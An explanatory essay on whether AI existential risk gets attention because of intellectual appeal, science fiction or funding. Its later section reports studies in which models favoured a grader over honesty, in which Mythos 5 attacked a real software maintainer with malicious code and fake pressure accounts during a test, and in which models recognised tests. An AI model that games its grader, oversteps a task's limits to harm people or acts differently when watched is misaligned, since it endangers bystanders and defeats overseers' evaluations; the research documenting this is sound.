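# Is AI Risk a Fashionable Problem? How Intellectual Appeal, Science Fiction and Money Shape Attention to It

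## What it means to call AI risk a fashionable problem

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss from which humanity could never recover. A few philosophers and programmers were writing about it by the early 2000s. Since about 2014 it has attracted well-known scientists, rich donors, AI companies and eventually politicians. For most of that time, critics have argued that people pay attention to AI risk because it is interesting to think about and familiar from science fiction, while likelier catastrophes are dull and get too little attention.

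### The terms and the worry

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) sets out the common definitions. A global catastrophic risk is a risk that a significant fraction of all humans will die, or that well-being will fall significantly across the globe. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of something comparably bad, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting world dictatorship. A war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt. "AI risk" is the usual shorthand for existential risk from advanced AI, while other harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, go by their own names.

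AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its researchers disagree about which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy. They also give evidence that many researchers use a narrower definition, which centres on catastrophic risks from future systems and treats bias and misinformation as marginal. Anyone who says that AI safety gets too much money needs to specify which definition they mean, because the broad one covers a much larger field.

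Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the basic worry from earlier writers. As AI systems become more capable, they carry out longer sequences of steps toward a goal with nobody supervising each step, and the goal may not be the one their designers intended. The score that a system learns to maximise may measure something slightly different from what people wanted (reward misspecification), or the system may acquire a goal that matched their wishes in training but departs from them in new circumstances (goal misgeneralisation). Whatever the goal, more resources will usually help, so a capable system would tend to gather them, at people's expense if necessary. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence. In the best-known illustration, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, improves itself, and ends up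 turning the earth into paperclip plants. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, makes a plainer argument, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Russell argues that AI will probably succeed, that success without constraints brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that people should therefore ask now how to get the benefits without the risks.

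Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to choose the causes where their money or work will do the most good. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a typical calculation. Training a guide dog in the United States cost about $40,000 in 2013, while an operation in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20. The money spent training one dog could keep 2,000 people from going blind. The movement's early charities worked on problems like these. The movement later supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, which is why critics of one are often critics of the other.

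### How the subject gained notice

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. A small portion of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, initially with a few people and for three years. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough's (2025) chapter on the institute's history, its early research was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one danger among several. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited, also covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology.

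The balance shifted in the early 2010s, as AI research came out of a long slump. Bostrom was then writing a book on catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). His change of focus could reflect how absorbing the subject was, the fact that the technology was starting to work, or both.

According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir on the forum LessWrong, Russell also raised the danger on a conference panel in 2013, and in April 2014, some months before Bostrom's book, he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. The field was still tiny. A press article from that year on the Oxford Martin School's site listed just four research bodies, one each in Oxford, Cambridge, Boston and Berkeley. Then *Superintelligence* became a best-seller, though The New Yorker's *The Philosopher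 of Doomsday* (2015) called it "a dense meditation" on AI. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, as did Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI.

AI risk had a prominent place at the Effective Altruism Global conference in the summer of 2015, which led the journalist Dylan Matthews to write a much-quoted article criticizing the focus on it. The next large rise in attention came in 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced the public to a capable system. That March, the Boston-based Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that named "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others were baffled, and a week later the teaching company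 DeepLearning.AI published a letter headed "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!"

Academic output grew in a similar way. Jehn and colleagues count about 10 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, with AI the largest single topic. By 2026, legislators and company heads routinely argued about AI risk in public.

### The charge and its wordings

The description of AI risk as fashionable goes back at least to 2015. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) called a preoccupation with superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid", a kind of foolishness that afflicts only the very intelligent. Evans attributed its appeal to vanity, since it must be pleasant to think of oneself as a saviour of mankind, and to income, since wealthy benefactors had paid for "a clutch of new organizations" that drew gifts away from better causes. Evans advised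 readers to ask who gains when an argument becomes fashionable.

The better half of the essay objects to the reasoning itself. Evans compares the case for AI safety to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and the mugger raises the offer. However small the chance that the mugger is honest, some promised sum is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the same way, Evans says, a tiny chance of saving billions of imaginary future people can justify almost any spending. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from tiny probabilities. It doesn't apply to those who think the chance of disaster is one in ten. Whether they are right is a question about AI, and examining their vanity can't settle it. Evans grants that superintelligent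 machines pose some danger but asserts, without giving figures, that other risks this century are more probable.

Evans supported the essay's argument by noting that GiveWell, a non-profit that rates charities by cost-effectiveness, refused to endorse any of the new AI organisations, but this evidence soon became outdated. GiveWell's staff had already been looking into the subject for some time. *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) contains their notes from a discussion with Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's institute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder that began as a GiveWell project, made AI safety a priority.

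The lawyer Karin Kuhlemann used the word "sexy" more carefully, first in a 2018 conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, and then in a journal article, *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*. Kuhlemann (2019) proposes that many of the risks commonly regarded as existential are sexy, meaning that they get more resources and air time. Unsexy risks are complex and build up gradually, so people neglect them, play them down or describe them as something else. In *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, written for effective altruists, Nathaniel Cooke describes sexy risks as neat to reason about and centred on technology, and unsexy ones as products of everyday behaviour that are hard to study and communicate. AI fits the first description well. Kuhlemann's candidate for the most neglected risk is human overpopulation. Many readers will disagree, but they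 can still accept that a risk's characteristics affect how much attention it gets.

In February 2025 a forum member writing as Non-zero-sum James (2025) worried in *Is AI x-risk becoming a distraction?* that interest in the "sexy" topic of AI was growing among effective altruists while the United States and Britain withdrew foreign aid. The post also calls AI safety "a valid concern".

An early forum commenter pointed to novelty, writing in effect that nuclear war is old and boring while robots are new and shiny. Newspapers took up the theme in 2023. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so not a neutral party, complained about a *Washington Post* article on how elite universities "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Critics in that article said that the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research"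 and that their proponents ignored many other catastrophes.

"Nerd-sniping" is slang for capturing clever people's attention with an absorbing puzzle, whether or not it is important. Ough uses the term without malice to describe dinners where Oxford seated potential donors next to exciting academics. At one dinner, Bostrom reportedly talked earnestly about existential risk, Martin was "blown away", and the institute followed. The anecdote is second-hand, since Martin has died and Bostrom cannot recall which dinner was which.

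### Four claims in one complaint

Someone who calls AI risk fashionable may mean any of the following:

- People join the field because the problem is interesting.
- Films, novels and the rest of the culture make the danger vivid.
- AI risk gets more effort than its size warrants.
- The belief that AI risk is real is therefore unreliable.

The first claim is about motives, and asking people why they took up AI risk gives some evidence about it. The second is about how stories affect audiences, which psychologists can test. To show that AI risk gets too much effort, a critic needs to know the size of the risk and the effort spent on it, and the same for whatever problem gets too little. The last claim is philosophical, and it requires a reason to think that what drew people to the belief had nothing to do with whether it is true.

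Infectious disease shows that a problem can fascinate researchers and feature in popular films while still being a real danger that receives no more effort than it deserves. Many epidemiologists find outbreaks fascinating, and in 2011 the film *Contagion* showed millions of viewers a new virus spreading around the world. Neither the fascination nor the film made a pandemic any less likely. Nine years later Covid-19 killed millions of people, and hardly anyone in 2020 thought that the world had prepared too much.

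The two remaining claims are separate, as the example of asteroids shows. *Preventing Human Extinction*, by Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage, puts the odds of an extinction-sized impact this century at around one in a million. A government could correctly accept that figure and still spend too much on asteroids because its ministers had enjoyed a film about one. Too much effort on a risk therefore doesn't show that the belief behind it is false. In his forum post, James likewise suspects that AI draws interest away from poverty and medicine, but he does not doubt that the danger is real.

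The complaint about effort also depends on where one looks. In the early 2010s existential risk had prestige in a few online communities and around Bostrom's institute, but it received very little money compared with what donors gave to universities or hospitals. A problem can be very fashionable in one small circle and almost unknown outside it, so a critic who is right about the circle's tastes may still overestimate how much priority the rest of the world gives the problem.

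There are three competing explanations for the attention to AI risk. The appeal explanation is that intellectual interest and cultural familiarity drove most of it. The argument-and-evidence explanation is that people found the case convincing and AI kept improving. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to one sceptic, credits the impact of *Superintelligence* to its clear explanation. The money-and-organisation explanation is that funders, institutes and companies produced the attention by paying for it and promoting it. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* supports this view by pointing to effective altruism's turn from global poverty to AI.

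The Oxford dinner fits all three explanations: Bostrom was absorbing company, he had an argument, and Martin had money. But the explanations make different predictions. If interest in AI risk comes mainly from the subject's appeal, it should follow novelty and storytelling and depend little on how well AI systems perform. If it comes mainly from argument and evidence, it should rise as the systems improve and reach people with no taste for the subject. If it comes mainly from money, researchers should move to where the grants are and gradually leave when the grants stop.

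## The case that intellectual appeal draws people in

The two best-known statements of the appeal explanation came from the journalist Dylan Matthews and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. Matthews wrote about effective altruists for Vox in August 2015, and Cegłowski spoke to a conference of web developers in Zagreb in October 2016. Between them they describe several attractions, each of which would lead people into a different mistake.

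### Work that suits the people who recommend it

Matthews's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reports on the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Matthews credited the movement with saving lives and with taking the suffering of farm animals seriously, but he worried that it was turning from global poverty, where it began, to AI research. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He also described the movement as "very white, very male" and full of people from the technology industry. He admitted that he might be overgeneralising, but he thought computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He retracted the criticism in 2026.

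The belief attracts people because it implies that their own work is the most important there is. Someone who feels this attraction will probably check the case for that work less strictly than the case for malaria nets, and may confuse what they are good at with what most needs doing.

Effective altruists have voiced the same suspicion. Several of them replied to Matthews in *effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement needed to take his criticisms seriously. In a later exchange on the movement's forum, one member asked whether it wasn't convenient that the best way to save the world was to do "cool AI stuff". This member thought novices had as much reason as experts to like the idea, since AI safety offered them a lively community and grants for little sacrifice. Another member answered that most people who try to enter the field face rejections and often poor mental health, and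 guessed that 25% to 65% of those who work on AI safety for altruistic reasons would be working in AI anyway. An anonymous critic on the edge of the movement suspected that effective altruists would be warning people about potatoes if potato farming were the trendy job.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, replied a few months later that Matthews had described the wrong people. He said the early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers than computer scientists, who had been rather resistant. Wiblin was studying genetics and economics when he began to worry about AI risk. He said almost everyone he knew in the field had first expected to use their skills on poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI risk to feel useful. A commenter added that computer scientists could make more money in industry, so a selfish programmer would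 do better to believe in earning a high salary and giving some of it away.

The commenter's point depends on salaries, which anyone could look up, though the comment gave no figures. The point is also weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers themselves. Wiblin based his points on people he knew. He was well placed to know a small community, but his friends were not a random sample of everyone who took up AI risk, and people rarely say they hold a belief because it flatters them. The forum member's range of 25% to 65% is also a guess.

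Even if Wiblin's account of the early adopters is accurate, it weakens Matthews's version of the charge more than it weakens the appeal explanation as a whole. A philosopher gains no job security from the idea that AI is dangerous, which counts against self-interest as the motive. But mathematicians and philosophers are just the people one would expect an abstract puzzle to attract, so their presence is, if anything, evidence of nerd-sniping.

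The self-interest version has another difficulty. Belief in AI risk is a poor choice for a programmer who wants to feel good about building AI, because it implies that ordinary AI work may be increasing the danger. One sceptic answered that the movement's proposals looked to him like attempts to make AI work without backfiring. On that reading, the belief lets people keep building AI with a clear conscience.

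### Very large numbers

When Matthews asked people at the conference to defend their priorities, they often answered with a calculation. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to the article, quotes the figures. Bostrom had estimated that the future could hold 10^52 human lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10^50. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10^20, would then save 10^30 lives in expectation. Bostrom himself put the gain lower, at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The two answers differ by a factor of ten billion but lead to the same conclusion.

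That insensitivity bothered Matthews. In the passages that *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints, he says attendees usually replied that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighs anything poverty relief could do. Like Evans, Matthews answered with Pascal's mugging, though in his version a wizard wants $10 for a spell that will save humanity.

Matthews also objected that people invent the probabilities. Nobody can tell whether giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on AI risk, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10^-17 or by 10^-65. Multiplied by 10^52 lives, the first figure gives an expected 10^35 lives saved, and the second gives a ten-trillionth of one life.

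Such sums appeal to people because a short calculation can leave them feeling that they have found the most important thing in the world. Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, a talk named after Bostrom's book, called such reasoning a "parlor trick" and said that it would make politics, malaria and war look unimportant. He compared it to the excuses people heard under communism, that everyday life would improve once the great project was complete. It would be a mistake to let one enormous, unmeasured number decide everything, because then no evidence about whether the work is succeeding could change the plan.

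Alexander replies in part that Matthews's lower estimate of the chance that a donation does any good, which he reads as 10^-66, is too small for anyone who thought about it to believe. To show how small it is, he describes an event of about that likelihood. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite hits him in mid-air, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, the newspaper that settles on his face reports an exact tie between Trump and Sanders, and he has just won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander puts the chance of all this at 10^-65, ten times higher than Matthews's estimate.

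So a person can reject the calculations about 10^52 lives and still think work on AI risk has a realistic chance of helping. Wiblin had earlier made a similar point about elections. He put the chance that one volunteer swings an American presidential race at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, yet people don't generally accuse campaign volunteers of being fooled by a tiny chance of a huge payoff.

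Alexander also says that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on the argument from tiny probabilities or use it very often. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, came up with the puzzle and presented it as an unsolved problem, not as a reason to donate. But Matthews was reporting what people at the conference told him, and GiveWell had already heard the same argument from MIRI's supporters and rejected it in 2012. The leading writers can disown an argument that their recruits find thrilling, and the recruits' reasons matter more in explaining why people join.

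The number of future lives at stake still can't explain why the movement settled on AI. As Alexander points out, the argument works just as well for asteroids, and scientists can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fairly well. Anyone moved only by 10^52 future lives would have to compare all the threats to them. The movement had some other reason for choosing AI, either because it judged AI to be the most likely of these threats or because it liked the subject.

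### Claims that overturn what people assume

Decades earlier, the sociologist Murray Davis had described one source of such liking. In *That's Interesting!* (1971), he asked why some theories become famous while others, just as well supported, vanish. He concluded that a theory catches on when it denies something its audience takes for granted, and that its truth has little to do with it. The general form is "What seems to be X is in reality non-X", and Davis sorted famous examples into twelve types. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, for instance, argued that suicide, which seems to be a private act, was a process characteristic of a whole society. Howard Becker argued that the label of deviant produces the strange behaviour that seems to earn it.

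A claim can fail to interest its audience in three ways. If it confirms what they believe, they say "That's obvious!" If it has no bearing on what they believe, they say "That's irrelevant!" If it denies everything they believe, they say "That's absurd!" An interesting claim denies one of their assumptions and leaves the rest intact. It should also imply that people ought to be doing something different from what they do now.

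The argument for AI risk fits this description closely. Most people assume that a computer is a tool and that a more intelligent being would also be wiser. The argument contradicts both assumptions without requiring anyone to give up physics or ordinary logic, and it leads to practical advice, which may be to change careers. Davis adds that specialists are often intrigued by claims that what laypeople believe is true after all. Cinema audiences had long been familiar with the idea of machines turning on their makers, but people who worked with computers usually didn't take it seriously. Bostrom told these specialists that the cinema audiences had been roughly right.

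Davis's scheme also explains why the rival problems seem dull. Cegłowski ended his talk with a saying he credits to John Rich, that many people will die of cholera if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains. Hardly anyone believes drains are unimportant, so an audience responds to a lecture on them with "That's obvious!" If attention works this way, people will systematically neglect dangers that everyone already acknowledges.

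Davis's evidence is thin, however. He looked for what widely circulated theories had in common, but he didn't compare them with forgotten ones or measure how interesting each was. He may well be right that surprise helps a theory spread, but the essay doesn't establish that truth makes so little difference. One of his own examples, that a table which looks solid and continuous consists of separate molecules, is both surprising and true.

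The theory implies that repeating a surprising claim should bore people once they accept it and take it for granted. If AI risk owed its following mostly to surprise, interest should have faded as the idea became commonplace. Instead, the literature kept growing through 2023, when newspapers covered the subject heavily, and by 2026 legislators were arguing about it. Surprise may have drawn in many of the first few hundred people, but it is a poor explanation for the growth in interest after that.

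### Long chains of reasoning and credit for strange conclusions

Cegłowski thought that the structure of the argument was part of its charm. People build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles, he said, then climb inside and pull up the ladder. He broke Bostrom's case into six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does.
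3. Many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics and not of neurons.
6. It would want to improve itself, and would do so repeatedly.

People enjoy following such a chain of premises to an astonishing conclusion, but small doubts about each premise compound. If six independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%. A listener who finds every step plausible can easily come away much more confident than that.

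The steps here aren't equally doubtful. The first is certain, and Cegłowski himself says most people will find the second easy to accept, so nearly all the doubt falls on the last two. AI could also do great harm without a machine redesigning itself, in which case the conclusion doesn't depend on this chain alone. Multiplying out the doubts is a good guard against certainty, but even a 26% chance of the disaster Bostrom describes would be reason enough for alarm.

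Cegłowski also complained that outlandish ideas bring status among enthusiasts. He said such ideas give a person credibility by showing the courage to follow a train of thought to its end. The attraction here is admiration from friends. A group that admires people for this will drift toward extreme views even if every member is honest, because anyone who stops at a moderate conclusion looks timid.

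Alexander describes the same habit as a virtue. He says one of effective altruism's founding beliefs is that when the math gives a weird answer, you should at least consider trusting it. People who reject every odd conclusion will miss the correct ones. His examples of weird answers include that someone who wants to cure disease may do more good as a hedge fund manager who donates than as a doctor, and that someone who wants to reduce suffering should think almost obsessively about chickens.

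Both men have a point, and which of them is right in a given case depends on whether anything can correct the reasoning afterwards. Alexander's examples also include sending money to Africa for praziquantel, a drug against parasitic worms, instead of giving it to a beggar at home. Doctors can count how many patients recover, so someone could find out if the sums were wrong. Predictions about superintelligence could not be checked this way in 2015, so a taste for bold conclusions could lead people far astray before anyone noticed.

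### Faith and heroism

Cegłowski thinks the deepest attraction is religious, and he calls it "Religion 2.0." In his account, a programmer who could never believe in God can imagine building one. A superintelligence would know everything and be able to do anything, and whether it was kind or diabolical would depend on how well its makers had written the code. Believers feel that time is short, and they need money. Cegłowski counts four promises of immortality: medical nanotechnology might keep the body young, a scanner might copy the brain into a computer, an AI might reconstruct the dead from other people's memories, and, if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

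On this account, people come for consolation, and their error is to keep believing whatever the evidence because losing the belief would hurt. Cegłowski recommends looking at such a movement from outside. In his example, if strangers in funny robes come to the door with a flawless argument that a UFO is on its way, you can learn more from their robes than from their argument.

The likeness is real, but the people who believe the four promises are mainly those who expect AI to go well. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone expects an apocalypse but gets little of the consolation. The promises therefore explain enthusiasm for superintelligence better than fear of it.

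Pessimists can also see themselves as heroes. Cegłowski uses the term "comic-book ethics" for the idea that a few lone heroes will save the world with technology and clever thinking. He says his industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that nobody wants to be Robin. People who see themselves this way will overrate what one brilliant person can do with a technical fix and underrate everything that requires negotiation. Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then the head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that the young men building AI hoped it would spare them "the messy stuff like politics and society".

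Wiblin disagreed that worrying about AI made people feel like superheroes. In the early days, he wrote, most people who worried about it felt powerless. They could see no clear path to a solution, and perhaps none existed. Most of them, including Wiblin, thought they were unqualified to do any of the relevant work. Many people who read the arguments became anxious and despondent.

This again is testimony about acquaintances, as is Cegłowski's remark about Batman, and both could be accurate about different people. People whom the idea made miserable could quietly drop it, while those it made feel important had reason to stay, start organisations and speak at conferences. A visitor would then mostly meet the second group, who are not a fair sample of everyone who heard the argument. To find out how common each reaction was, the two men would have needed a survey that included people who read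 *Superintelligence* and then went back to their old jobs, and neither had one.

### Whether experiments can now correct the argument

"AI risk is string theory for computer programmers," Cegłowski said. String theory describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and critics complain that nobody can test it. He thought AI risk was likewise fun to think about and, "given our current technology", impossible to test by experiment. The other attractions he lists would matter much less if experiments were possible. Enjoying a subject does no harm when experiments regularly disprove its appealing ideas, but without experiments, the ideas that survive may simply be the ones that clever people like best.

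Cegłowski made the claim in 2016 and limited it to the technology of the time. Since then, researchers have been able to test parts of the worry on working systems, including in two studies from 2026.

The first concerns the old fear that a system trained by reward will learn to pursue the reward instead of what its designers wanted. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves exactly like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers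 a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used the style. They took the rate in the copy whose documents said the grader favoured the style and subtracted the rate in the copy whose documents said users favoured it. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative one means it follows the users'. They compared the rates as logarithms of the odds, so that a change still shows up when a model uses one style almost all the time. As a check, they trained several models to please one party each, and on short tasks the method identified that party every time.

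The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also generally grew during training across 14 sets of coding tasks. The paper's claims cover only the kinds of task tested, mostly programming, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. Still, researchers could now track during training what had been a thought experiment about misdirected goals.

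The other study followed an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had left internet access on, the usual safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

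Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with a simulated internet. During long tasks, a model condenses its work into a summary from time to time and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

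This bears on Cegłowski's objection to the idea that a machine could talk intelligently about Shakespeare and still turn people into paper clips. He expected a complex mind to have complex motives. Mythos 5 is far from the paperclip machine, but it could give the right answer about the harm and still continue with its task, so intelligent conversation is weaker evidence of good conduct than he supposed. The behaviour may have been closer to recklessness than to a settled hostile aim. The models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

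Neither experiment can show that people had good reasons to worry in 2015, since nobody had these results then. But experiments like these can now show that someone who enjoys the subject is wrong about part of it, and some results have been reassuring. In other tests, UK AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

But the institute could not rule out that those models behaved well because they recognised a test. The same problem affects the replays. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models that did not attack, also showed more signs of suspecting a test of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too often aware that it was in a simulation. As models get better at spotting tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of how they would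 behave outside one.

Some of the worry is harder to test. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues its grader's approval is most likely to go wrong when no grader is present or when the grader no longer has power over it. Researchers can imitate that situation, but they can't safely create it with a system that really is beyond control. They also can't observe a machine more capable than all of humanity before one exists, or study human extinction by experiment.

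Cegłowski opened his talk with a danger of this sort that scientists were able to assess by calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. AI researchers have measurements of existing models, but no comparable laws for calculating what a superintelligent one would do.

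## The case that attention followed argument and evidence

If people took up AI risk because the arguments were hard to refute, some should have done so when it could not help their reputations, and their forecasts of AI progress should have been more accurate than most.

### A subject with no prestige

Some of the debate is older than the institutes that now conduct it. The Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s, included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Maxwell Tabarrok read their archived forum and writes in *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023) that he was surprised by how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk they had covered in 1996.

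The early Extropians had no money and little respect. Max More, who helped found the Extropy Institute as a graduate student, recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that it started "with no money", before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the group's mailing list, quotes a press report on life extension, another of the group's interests, in which a gerontologist complains that enthusiasts hurt the cause with "outrageous statements that have no basis in fact".

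By 2015 AI risk had been the subject of a best-selling book and had some wealthy supporters, but it was still faintly embarrassing. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, who joined the effective altruists in about 2013, recalls that a machine takeover seemed fanciful and spending serious money to prevent one seemed even more so. Comparisons to *Terminator* were common, and so was eye-rolling. These memories are better evidence of ridicule than of damaged careers. One member of the effective altruism forum says that many people took lower-paid or less glamorous jobs to work on AI safety, but that some of those jobs later became well paid and fairly glamorous.

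Fashion is a poor explanation for why the first few dozen people took up AI risk. People follow fashions to win approval, and in the 1990s someone who wrote about machine takeover could hope for little approval beyond that of a mailing list. The pleasure of the puzzle is a better explanation, since people will work for years on a problem that absorbs them even if it impresses nobody else.

The situation had changed by the summer of 2015. At the conference that Matthews attended, Musk, Bostrom and Russell sat on the main AI panel with Nate Soares of MIRI. Computer scientists elsewhere mostly ignored the subject, but an ambitious young effective altruist could see that it had the most prominent place there. So we can't rule out fashion as a motive for anyone who joined after that, even though the subject had low standing in the wider world.

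### What Matthews takes back

Matthews's 2015 article was the best-known accusation of nerd-sniping. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". When he went to the conference, OpenAI did not exist, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

He changed his mind because of what three people he met there went on to do. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety group Redwood Research.

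In 2015, these people were all willing to believe that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and that helping people adapt might be among the best uses of a career. Matthews regrets having dismissed that possibility. He doesn't say he should have accepted their estimates of the danger, or their ranking of AI against other causes. They disagreed with one another about both then, when Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time, and they still do.

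He blames two rules of thumb. One was to wait for mainstream institutions to act. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, or have too little reason to try. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go, and businesses were badly unprepared for Covid-19.

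The other rule was a distaste for anything that resembled futurism. Matthews saw himself as "a grumpy empiricist". He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an argument that needed several leaps of imagination seemed vaguely frivolous to him. He suspects that much of academia shares this prejudice.

Both rules are better than this one failure suggests. Leading computer scientists signed a joint statement about extinction in May 2023, so someone who waited for them got the signal eight years after Matthews's article. That delay is serious for a donor deciding whether to start a research field, but tolerable for most other people. A distaste for futurism also protects people from many bad predictions, and Matthews still calls this kind of speculation "fraught with difficulties".

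He proposes instead giving much more trust to the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago. He cites the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment is on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

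Matthews admits that this rule is blunt. The cases he drew it from were also not a random sample. He spoke to many people at the conference and doesn't remember all of them, and the three he describes all became influential. Anyone there who made a confident prediction that failed, or who devoted a career to AI safety without success, is less likely to appear in such an essay.

He also doesn't think economic growth of 30% a year is the most likely outcome, and he doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert soon, but he promises to hear such claims out. His model for this is a story the writer Keith Gessen told about Edward Keenan, a historian who argued that the collectivisation of Soviet farms mattered more than the Bolshevik Revolution. In Gessen's story, people could tell Keenan he was crazy, but nobody would have called him a fool.

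Matthews says in the essay that he has left journalism and works for Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Because he changed sides and then joined the largest funder of the side he had criticized, he is not an independent witness, and his change of mind is weak evidence by itself. But anyone can check the forecasts he relies on, so their value as evidence doesn't depend on his independence.

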